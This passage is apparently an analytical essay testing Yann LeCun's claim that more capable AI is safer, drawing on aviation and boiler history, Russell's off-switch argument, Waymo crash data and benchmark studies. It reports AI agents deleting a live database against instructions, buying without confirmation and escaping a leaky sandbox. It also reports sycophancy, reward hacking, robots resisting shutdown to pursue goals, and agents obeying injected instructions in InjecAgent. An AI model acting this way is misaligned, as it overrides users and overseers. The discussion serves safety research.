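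The same paper partly supports LeCun. Dulac and colleagues consider add-on protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues prefer to remove hazards from the design, for example by using less dangerous materials or making the system simpler. This is close to LeCun's view that safety belongs in the design. But they think designers achieve safety by analysing hazards specifically, and they do not expect it to follow from better performance.

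### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is especially hard to reconcile with the turbojet claim because it began with better turbojets. Boeing wanted a more fuel-efficient version of the 737, which regulators had first certified in 1967, so it chose new engines from CFM, a joint venture between the two manufacturers LeCun named.

The engines saved fuel partly by having larger fans. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing had to mount the new engines further forward and higher than the old ones. In that position, they tended to push the nose up slightly when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls.

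Boeing responded with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Accounts of its purpose differ in emphasis, but in all of them Boeing added it to deal with a side effect of the new engines. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) wrote in its preliminary findings that Boeing developed MCAS to address stability issues that the engines and their placement caused in certain conditions. AVweb's *Review Panel* describes it as a way to mimic the feel of earlier 737s. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes it as part of a system that improves handling at certain speeds and angles of attack.

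On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, an error nobody had caught. MCAS relied on that one sensor, so it reacted as if the nose were dangerously high and pushed it down. The pilots used a switch to trim the nose back up, but MCAS reset when they released the switch and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each push moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position, so the pushes added up until the pilots could no longer counter them with the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

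On 10 March 2019, false data from a single sensor set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The plane crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. That brought the death toll to 346 across two 737 MAX crashes, neither of which began with an engine failure.

The FAA (2020) grounded the aircraft in the United States three days after the second crash and later required changes to the software:

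| MCAS before the crashes | MCAS after the redesign |
|---|---|
| Relied on one angle-of-attack sensor | Uses both sensors and does not activate because one is faulty |
| Could push the nose down again and again | Pushes once each time the angle becomes high |
| Moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, wherever it already was | Stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the elevator |

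Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures for pilots, who had not initially known that MCAS existed, as DW's *Boeing, FAA slammed for plane crashes* reported. FAA staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. None of this work made the aircraft faster or cheaper to run.

Airlines thought the 737 MAX was a better aircraft than the one it replaced. It was more efficient, and before the first crash it had become Boeing's best-selling jet, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX programme at Boeing, evidently judged it by something other than accidents, because even after the crashes he told investigators, "I do challenge the suggestion that the development was a failure."

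LeCun could reply that the MAX was badly engineered. MCAS could move the tail based on a single sensor, which is poor design by any standard, and the House committee found that the system did not meet Boeing's own requirements for it. The MAX therefore differs from the Mars lander, where every part did its job. The MAX also returned to service with the same engines, so passengers did not have to give up efficiency to get safety. These are fair points, and they show that an aircraft can have better engines and still be safe. But the better engines did not by themselves make the MAX safe, which took separate work on the rest of the aircraft that Boeing at first did badly.

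Having a regulator did not prevent the crashes either. The FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017, and an international panel found that the agency knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. So the MAX is also evidence that a safety provision does not work merely because it exists.

The comparison with AI is closest when a company puts a more capable model into a product designed for a weaker one. The new model may do better on every test its makers run and still be dangerous in that product. LeCun's own explanation of the Hugging Face incident fits this pattern, since he says the agents did as they were asked and got out because the sandbox was leaky.

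### High-pressure steam

The makers of early high-pressure steam engines had much less experience to draw on than Boeing, which had a century of aviation behind it, and for decades power grew faster than safety. James Watt's engines of the late 18th century ran at close to atmospheric pressure, and Watt opposed going much higher because he thought it dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, engineers such as Richard Trevithick in Britain and Oliver Evans in the United States built engines that used much higher pressure. These were smaller and lighter for the same power, which made them far better for boats and locomotives, but their boilers stored more energy and exploded when they burst.

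The US Commissioner of Patents estimated in 1848 that 233 explosions on American steamboats had killed more than 2,500 people since 1816. The figure shows that a commercially successful machine can go on killing people for a generation, though it doesn't prove that each boat became more dangerous, since deaths rose partly because traffic grew. Boat owners had a reason to avoid explosions, which destroyed their boats, but they also competed on speed, and a crew could go faster by holding the safety valve shut.

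People responded with measures specifically for safety. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia ran government-funded experiments to find out why boilers burst. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, which required yearly pressure tests, limited the working pressure and introduced licences for engineers on passenger steamboats. The 1852 law did not cover factory boilers. In 1905 one exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted boiler rules two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers followed with a national code in 1915.

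Better steel and manufacturing also made boilers safer over this period, so LeCun can credit ordinary engineering with some of the improvement. Engineers also largely wrote the codes, which set down what a good boiler was. For boilers, "better" came to include "safe" partly because engineers and legislators required boilers to be safe.

### Bridges that don't fall down

In *Provably Beneficial AI*, Stuart Russell (2017) pointed out that civil engineers say they design bridges, without adding that the bridges will stay up, because safety is already part of the job. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, shares LeCun's premise that safety should not be a separate speciality. But he used the example to ask whether the field of AI could change how it defines itself, and he called for a change in the general direction of AI research.

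LeCun and Russell disagree about what AI researchers already do. LeCun assumes that they resemble bridge builders, for whom a design that collapses is a bad design. Russell thinks that the field has left safety out of its definition of success. AI, like economics and statistics, takes the objective as given. Researchers ask how well a system achieves its objective, and someone else is supposed to have chosen a good one. By that standard, a system that is "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we really want" counts as excellent, even though improving it makes the problem worse.

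Russell's proposal shows what building safety into the definition might involve. He wants a machine whose only aim is to realise human values. It is uncertain at first what those values are, and learns about them from human behaviour. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off, but a robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave the switch alone.

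Suppose the robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*, and it doesn't know *U*. If it goes ahead, it can expect the average value, E[*U*]. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it proposes the action and lets the person decide, and the person stops it whenever *U* is negative, it can expect E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never less than E[*U*] or 0.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the action being worth +10 and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 6 on average, because the person stops the action if it is worth −10. The robot therefore gains 4 on average by leaving the person in control.

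Now suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is good. Going ahead is worth 9.8 and letting the person decide is worth 9.9, so the gain from asking has shrunk to 0.1. If asking takes even a little of the person's time, the robot will do better, by its own estimate, not to ask. That is fine if the robot is right, but if it is wrong, the person has lost the chance to stop it.

The robot accepts correction because it is uncertain about human values, and a more capable robot may well be less uncertain, if it has learned more about people or merely become more confident. The result also depends on the person knowing what is good for them and deciding correctly, but Russell describes humans as irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed. His scheme is theoretical, and he presented it as a starting point that researchers would have to make more realistic.

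Russell agrees with LeCun that the market will help. He listed strong economic incentives among his reasons for optimism, since even fairly unintelligent systems need to know something about human values if they work around people. He imagined a headline about a household robot that cooks the family's cat for dinner, and no company could go on selling such a robot. A photo-labelling program has the same problem on a small scale, because some mistakes are far more offensive than others, and a program that treats them all alike will eventually embarrass its maker.

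### Is alignment a kind of capability?

Some people go further than Russell and argue that making AI useful and making it aligned are much the same job. "Alignment is capability", an essay from December 2025, makes this argument. Almost every request depends on things people leave unsaid. Someone who asks an AI system for a cheaper household budget doesn't want it to cancel their medicine. A system that misses this is misaligned, and it is also bad at budgeting. If no system can be highly capable without understanding what people mean, then companies that want capability will have to solve alignment along the way.

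This is LeCun's argument with "aligned" in place of "safer", and it faces the same dilemma. On a broad definition, alignment means doing what the developers intend. The developers of a chess program intend it to win, so a program that wins more often is better aligned, and almost any gain in capability counts as a gain in alignment. A narrower definition concerns only what the system is trying to do, so a weak chess program that is trying to win is perfectly aligned even though it plays badly. The fear that a powerful system will pursue the wrong aim is about alignment in this narrow sense, and a program's strength at chess is no evidence of whether it is aligned in that sense.

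The case for a "negative alignment tax" is stronger because it concerns facts. AI researchers use "alignment tax" to mean the extra money or time needed to align a system, or the performance lost in aligning it. The tax is negative if alignment work makes the system more useful.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newly trained LLM only continues text, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers, and developers train it to give the kind of answer people prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to align AI with human wishes. It made LLMs less likely to produce toxic or dangerous text and much easier to use. Companies adopted it because a chatbot without it would have had trouble finding customers.

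RLHF is good evidence that safety and usefulness can improve together. But it trains a model towards whatever the raters reward. If a company told its raters to ignore danger and reward only helpfulness, it would probably get a model that was just as useful to most customers, and more useful to those who complain that chatbots refuse too much. The part of RLHF that prevents harm may therefore make a model less useful to some customers, even if RLHF as a whole makes it more useful. Raters also cannot penalise a harmful action that looks harmless to them.

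A negative average alignment tax doesn't guarantee that companies will adopt the most important safety methods. Suppose a company has ten ways to improve alignment, and nine of them attract customers. The tenth stops the system from deceiving its developers in rare circumstances, but makes it slower and has no effect on sales. The average tax might be negative, yet a company that followed the market would still leave out the tenth. Supporters of the idea can accept this. They advise looking for methods that improve both capability and safety, because competing companies will adopt those without being forced to. That advice is sensible even if some safety work will always involve a tradeoff.

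Much of what makes AI more capable has nothing to do with alignment in the narrow sense. Faster chips and better training algorithms help a system achieve its aims, whatever they are. They have also helped LLMs understand instructions, which is a benefit because misunderstandings often cause harm. But a system can understand what someone wants without wanting it too, just as a good con artist understands his victims without sharing their goals.

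### Competence and goals

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general form of this point the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is true, a system doesn't acquire good goals simply by becoming more capable.

The thesis concerns which combinations of capability and goals are possible, not how likely they are. The way companies train AI might make capable systems with harmful goals very rare, and the thesis would still be true. It therefore refutes the claim that capability guarantees safety, but not the weaker claim that the two tend to go together. The evidence for the weaker claim is measured correlations between capability and safety.

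LeCun makes a similar separation when he argues against fears of an AI takeover. He told TIME that there is "no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over", and that the people who want to lead are mostly not the most intelligent. He thinks the desire to dominate evolved in social species. Orangutans, which he describes as non-social, are almost as smart as humans and have no such desire. He told Fridman that an AI system would have this desire only if someone hardwired it in.

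This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that intelligence by itself produces ambition. But if intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, there is no obvious reason it should bring a wish to obey or to avoid hurting people. LeCun doesn't think it does. He says AI will be submissive because "this is the way we're going to build them", with objectives and guardrails that engineers put in deliberately. His position is consistent, but it means safety comes from those objectives and guardrails, and a system could become more capable without them. The slogan about the better turbojet instead implies that safety comes from improvement in general.

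Russell would add that a system may seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Whatever its main goal, it is more likely to succeed if it keeps running and has more resources. In his example, a robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it has been switched off. So leaving out the desire to dominate may not make a system safe if it has the wrong goal and is good at planning. LeCun's guardrails are meant to rule out such plans, but whether they could is a separate question, as is the related problem of reward hacking.

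Near the end of the interview with Fridman, LeCun said that all the mistakes humanity makes come from a lack of intelligence or knowledge, which he considers related. Even if he is right about mistakes, people also do harm on purpose, and knowing more makes them better at it. His optimism is most plausible for errors a system makes while trying to do what people want.

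## Whether more capable systems make fewer mistakes

Driverless cars are probably the best evidence that more capable systems make fewer honest errors. Most of their mistakes are failures of skill, such as overlooking a cyclist or misjudging a gap in traffic, and a more capable car should make fewer of them. AI systems that write text and operate software go wrong in more ways, and some of their faults have barely declined as the systems improved.

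### Driverless cars

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Waymo, they had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (about 183 instead of 1,024).

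To estimate how often human drivers would have crashed, Waymo uses police crash records and mileage figures for the places it serves, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's own count includes crashes that were someone else's fault. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal paper, used the same method.

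The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has checked Waymo's record independently in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with 977 incidents that driverless-car companies had reported to the federal road safety regulator between July 2021 and December 2024. They dropped about a quarter, mainly because it happened off the public road, a person was driving, or there was no real crash. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, since the records for human drivers contain only reported crashes. About 22% met that standard, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo.

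Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the crashes studied than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars had 4% more crashes than people, though the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The gap is partly because IIHS also counted crashes that hurt nobody. IIHS also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, without adjusting for the busy districts where Waymo's taxis spend much of their time.

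Both studies cover little or no driving on snow and leave out motorways, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate their crash rates. Waymo's figures show that its cars crash less than people do, but they pool the results of all its software versions, so they don't show whether each better version was safer than the one before.

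### Why good driving is nearly the same as safe driving

In Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, explains the results by saying that Waymo's cars don't get distracted or drunk and, as far as the researchers know, don't speed. Paying constant attention and predicting other drivers well help a car both reach its destination and avoid crashes. A crash also ruins the trip, so passengers and the company count it as a failure. Engineers learn about it at once and can study the car's recordings.

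The gains are largest in crashes that depend mainly on the car's own driving, and smaller in those caused by another driver's inattention. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

A car can still drive well without driving safely. A taxi would complete more trips in a day if it broke the speed limit, but Waymo designs its cars to obey it. Some dangerous situations are also so rare that a car can perform well in ordinary traffic without being able to handle them. In 2023 another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car dragged her and probably injured her further, and Cruise's programme later shut down. Knowing what to do when a person is trapped under the car is a different skill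 from driving across town.

Waymo also does a lot of separate safety work. Before releasing new software, Waymo checks it against acceptance criteria and compiles a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is reasonable. Its cars can ask a human for help in unusual situations, which the company considers part of why it could expand safely. This is consistent with LeCun's view of cars, since he accepts testing and official approval for driver-assistance systems. But one of the clearest successes of capable AI came from this work as well as from greater capability.

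### One score for capability

Car safety can be measured by counting an outcome that everybody wants to avoid. LLMs can go wrong in different ways, such as misinforming a user, flattering one or treating two groups of people differently, and improvement in one respect may not bring improvement in another. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) therefore compared many safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, with a single measure of capability. They worried that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing.

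Their method had three steps.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, so that no test counted for more just because its scores varied more.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. Each model's position along that line was its capability score. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model, scored 4.85, while a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.
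3. They gave the same models a safety benchmark, with the scale arranged so that a higher score always meant safer. They ranked the models on capability and on safety and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 100% if the more capable model is always the safer one, −100% if it is always the less safe one, and near zero if there is no pattern.

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with capability tests is largely another test of capability.

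| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids common American stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Calibration error | Has confidence that matches its accuracy | 20.1%* |
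| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safety training | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less harmfully in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Knows less that would help with weapons or cyberattacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

*With accuracy on a test of general knowledge, instead of the capability score.

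Scores on about half of the benchmarks rose strongly with capability. This is good evidence for LeCun's view, since a company could raise those scores by training a larger model on more data. Ren and colleagues reached a similar practical conclusion and advised safety researchers to leave such problems to general progress and work on those that will persist.

But the other half is evidence against a general rule. More capable models were better at recognising immoral acts on ETHICS, yet they behaved worse in the games of MACHIAVELLI, which suggests that moral knowledge doesn't by itself produce moral behaviour. The steepest decline, on WMDP, is weak evidence about mistakes. A model that knows more biology and chemistry will also know more that could help a weapons maker, so that result concerns misuse, as does resistance to jailbreaks.

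These correlations compare models from different developers, who also trained them differently, so they can't show that capability caused the differences. A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences are. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed what models can do and how they train them.

### False statements and false confidence

TruthfulQA uses 817 questions to test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on it correlate strongly with capability, which suggests that more capable models make fewer false statements that come from ignorance or from copying popular myths. Even among base models, which have had no training as chatbots, the correlation was 69.7%. But the test is narrow, and a better score doesn't show how often a model invents facts in ordinary use.

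Sycophancy produces false statements of another kind. If a user says that a wrong answer looks right to them, a sycophantic model agrees, even if it would have answered correctly when asked neutrally. More knowledge does not fix this, because the model may already have the knowledge it needs. Ren and colleagues found almost the same trend in base models, with a correlation of −65.6%, so the training that teaches chatbots to please people does not seem to explain it.

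A false statement also does less damage if the model marks it as uncertain. Researchers call a model well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Whether calibration improves with capability depends heavily on how one measures it. The correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for the Brier score, a common measure of the quality of predictions, but 20.1% for calibration error alone.

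The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. For a model that is always equally confident, it has two parts:

Brier score = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *p* is the share of answers it gets right. Only the part containing *c* measures calibration, and the rest depends on accuracy.

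Suppose a modest model is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A stronger model is right 90% of the time but assigns 100% confidence to every answer. Its Brier score is much better, at 0.10, even though it is overconfident and gives users no warning when an answer is wrong. A company that reported only Brier scores could appear to have made its model better at expressing uncertainty when it had only made it more accurate.

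### AI agents: success and reliability

An AI agent can act on its mistakes. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites both incidents as reasons to measure more than how often agents succeed. The Princeton group behind the paper, which includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

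The researchers tested the models on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 GAIA questions, which may require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers used its airline tasks, where the agent can change bookings and issue refunds, but kept only 26 of the 50 because an earlier study had found errors in the others.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made the agent's tools fail at random and changed the format of its data. When the agent finished, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another LLM read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious each violation was.

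Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in consistency. If an agent completes a task with probability *p*, their measure of its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each complete 60% of tasks. Agent A completes the same 60 tasks out of 100 every time, so its consistency is 1, and its owner can learn not to assign it the other 40. Agent B has a 60% chance on every task, so its consistency is 0.04. It will almost certainly complete any given task at least once in five attempts, but it has an 8% chance of succeeding all five times.

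| Property | What happened in newer models |
|---|---|
| Same result when repeating a task | Little improvement |
| Coping with failed tools and changed formats | Already good in most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
| Confidence that matches the success rate | Clear improvement |
| Telling likely successes from likely failures | Some improvement on τ-bench, none or worse on GAIA |
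| Following rules, tested on τ-bench | Far fewer violations |

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task and doesn't always use the same one. Agents had become better at estimating how often they would succeed, but on the GAIA benchmark they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong. An agent that is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check.

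The study supports LeCun somewhat more than its headline suggests. Several of the measures deliberately exclude the benefit of succeeding more often. Robustness, for example, is the success rate under difficult conditions divided by the normal success rate. An agent whose normal success rate rises from 60% to 90% makes a quarter as many mistakes, but its robustness score stays the same if rewording the instructions still reduces its success rate by the same proportion. The overall reliability score also omits rule-following, where the most capable model from each company did best.

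Some of the small gain in overall reliability may just be the gain in accuracy counted again, because the researchers measured predictability with the Brier score, which improves when a model merely becomes more accurate. The tests also covered only two kinds of work, with one software setup for each.

Rabanser and colleagues anticipated the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable. They agreed that an agent that never fails must be consistent and can safely be certain of everything. But they thought this would remain irrelevant in practice, because agents are far from perfect and people keep giving them harder tasks. LeCun could answer that agents don't need to be perfect, only better than the people or machines they replace, as Waymo's cars are. That answer is fair where someone has measured the failures of both the agents and what they replace, including the rare failures.

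### How the average can improve while the worst failures remain

Suppose a company has an agent that attempts 10,000 filing jobs a month and completes 80% of them properly. Of the 2,000 failures, 1,980 are harmless, such as putting a document in the wrong folder, and 20 permanently delete something. A newer agent completes 95% of the jobs properly. It has only 480 harmless failures, but it still permanently deletes something 20 times.

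The newer agent has cut failures by three quarters. But if a harmless failure costs $10 to fix and a deletion costs $5,000, the monthly cost of failures falls only from $119,800 to $104,800, or by about an eighth. The company would be right to call the new agent more capable, but most of the danger would remain.

A developer trying to raise the success rate has little reason to work on the deletions. Eliminating all 20 would raise the older agent's success rate from 80% to 80.2%, while halving the harmless failures would raise it to 89.9%. The developer is likely to work on the worst failures only if it counts them separately or gives them much more weight.

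Rabanser and colleagues give severe violations more weight. Their measure of risk multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are, with 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a severe one. An agent that commits minor violations on 8% of tasks has the same risk, 0.02, as one that commits severe violations on 2%. The weights are a matter of judgement, and many owners would consider a deleted database far more than four times as bad as a misnamed folder. The researchers also kept this measure out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could look safe on average.

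The pattern in the filing example did not appear on τ-bench, where severe violations were rare and the newest agents broke fewer rules overall. But the test included only 130 attempts, five at each of 26 tasks. If an agent did something disastrous once in every 1,000 attempts, a test that small would have only about a 12% chance of catching it. Waymo needed far more evidence than that, and after 271 million miles it still can't give a separate figure for deaths.

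### The review of July 2026

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on the failures of LLM agents, covering 19 benchmarks, and concluded that improvements in capability and safety appear to be "only partially correlated". This judgement came from comparing studies, whereas Ren and colleagues calculated a correlation.

Much of their evidence on safety comes from two older benchmarks. ToolEmu, from 2023, put agents in charge of simulated bank accounts, health records and smart homes. Even the safest agent had potentially severe failures in 23.9% of cases, often because the instructions were vague and it made an assumption instead of asking. InjecAgent, from 2024, hid malicious instructions in material the agent had to read for a legitimate task. An agent running on GPT-4 followed them about 24% of the time, and 47% when the researchers strengthened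 the wording.

Those rates are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, but the InjecAgent results include a more useful comparison. Models with additional safety training were much less vulnerable than models of similar general ability without it. That is hard to explain if safety simply follows from capability. It is also encouraging, because developers can improve safety by working on it directly.

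Albayaydh and colleagues also reported progress that fits LeCun's view. Agents had become much better at choosing the right tool for a single request, at short tasks on the web and at well-defined programming jobs. They cited work by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, on the length of task an agent can complete half the time. METR attributed much of the increase in that length to agents becoming more reliable and recovering better from errors. Long jobs require this. If a job has 100 steps and any error ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes 90% of the time. So companies that want agents to do longer jobs have a strong reason to remove common errors. But an agent that finishes a job half the time may still fail disastrously on some of its other attempts.

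Checking an agent's work separately can also help more than replacing the agent with a more capable one. On TravelPlanner, where an agent has to plan a trip within a budget and other constraints, GPT-4 produced an acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. A stronger reasoning model succeeded about 10% of the time. When researchers combined such models with separate programs that checked the plans, the best version succeeded about 65% of the time. LeCun could reasonably call the whole combination a better AI system, but the gain came largely from the checking programs.

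### Which mistakes need separate work

More capable systems tend to make fewer of the mistakes that spoil a task and that somebody notices. A car that doesn't detect a pedestrian, a chatbot that repeats a myth and an agent that picks the wrong tool all do worse at things their makers are already trying to improve. Developers don't need a special interest in safety to fix these errors, and LeCun's claim holds up well here.

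The idea that more capable systems make fewer mistakes holds up less well when a system can make the mistake and still succeed most of the time. For example, an agent may guess a missing detail instead of asking, and the better its guesses, the less often anyone will object. Users may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Anyone who runs each task only once won't notice that an agent is inconsistent. Normal development won't reduce these problems until someone looks for them.

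Calibration may be an example of this. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that more accurate models were hardly better calibrated, but by 2026 Rabanser and colleagues saw a clear improvement in agents. The two groups used different tests, so the change is uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that companies had deliberately trained for calibration, but couldn't confirm it because the companies keep their training methods private. If they are right, LeCun can say that good engineers dealt with the problem in the ordinary course of making better AI. But the engineers did so by making calibration a separate goal, which greater accuracy had not achieved by itself.

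Measuring more things won't help if the measure is wrong. A system may learn to score well in ways its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Reward hacking doesn't count as a mistake by that score, and a more capable system may be better at it.

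## Guardrails in a system that searches for the best plan

LeCun's objective-driven AI gives the turbojet claim its most technical form. Such a system would predict the consequences of many possible plans, discard those that break a guardrail and carry out the best of the rest. Better predictions would make the system more useful and help its guardrails catch harmful plans. But a more capable system can also search more plans, so it has more chances to find a harmful one that the guardrails miss.

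### How the system would choose what to do

LeCun proposed the design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a set of slides for a Harvard lecture, gives a shorter version and dates from the same month as the turbojet remark. A household robot built this way would go through four steps when someone asked it for coffee.

1. It uses its cameras and other sensors to estimate the current state of the world, such as where the cup, the furniture and the people are.
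2. It proposes sequences of actions that might get the coffee to the person.
3. Its world model predicts, one action at a time, the states that each sequence would lead to.
4. It discards every sequence that breaks a guardrail in any predicted state, and picks the one with the lowest task cost from those left.

The robot need not carry out the whole sequence. It can take the first few actions, look around again and make a new plan, which engineers call model predictive control. In symbols, the choice is a constrained minimisation:

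Choose *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ to minimise *C*(*s*ₙ)

subject to *G*ᵢ(*s*ₜ) ≤ 0 for every guardrail *i* and every step *t*,

where *s*ₜ = *W*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ).

- *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ are the *n* actions in the plan.
- *s*₀ is the estimated current state of the world, and *s*ₜ is the predicted state after action *t*.
- *W* is the world model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state.
- *C* is the task cost, which measures how far the final state is from the goal.
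- *G*ᵢ is a guardrail, which is zero or negative when a state is acceptable and positive when it isn't.

For example, a guardrail might be 0.5 minus the distance in metres between the robot's arm and the nearest person. It is positive whenever the arm is closer than half a metre. The task cost here depends only on the final state, but the guardrails apply at every step, so the robot is not allowed to knock someone over even if it then places the cup perfectly.

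LeCun's slides describe slightly weaker guardrails. They are "immutable" cost terms, which the system minimises together with the task cost. Immutable means that learning cannot change them, but a large enough reduction elsewhere in the sum can still outweigh them. If breaking a guardrail adds 50 points to its cost term and cuts the task cost by 60, the system will break it. Engineers can prevent this by giving guardrails enormous weight or by making them strict conditions, as in the formula. But sometimes no plan satisfies strict conditions. A car that must have no predicted chance of hitting anyone could never drive, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

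### Why better predictions should help

Guardrails of this kind check predictions, so they can only stop harm that the world model predicts. Suppose that, out of 1,000 plans that would make the robot bump into someone, its world model predicts the collision in 900. The guardrail stops those and passes the other 100. If a better model predicts 990, only 10 harmful plans get through. The better model also makes fewer mistakes about doors and slippery floors, so the robot delivers the coffee more often. The same improvement makes the robot safer and more useful, which is what LeCun says happens with turbojets. By contrast, he thinks almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

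The design has two further advantages. First, it makes explicit plans, which people or other programs can check before the system acts. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests checking each plan for catastrophic states, if researchers can learn to read the world model's internal representations. Second, the system can plan for uncertainty. LeCun's slides include an option to plan for the worst case. If a pedestrian might turn left or right, a plan then passes only if it is acceptable either way.

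Good predictions don't help if no guardrail covers the danger. A robot may correctly predict that it will leave hot coffee within a toddler's reach and do it anyway, because its guardrails cover only collisions. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show whether a world model is safe.

Wang and colleagues also warn that a compact model of the world may lose information about hazards. This matters for LeCun's version because his company, AMI Labs, is developing world models that ignore unpredictable details. Ignoring them saves a lot of computation, since a robot doesn't need to predict how every leaf outside the window will move. But a toddler's next step is also hard to predict, and the guardrail can't account for it if the model leaves it out.

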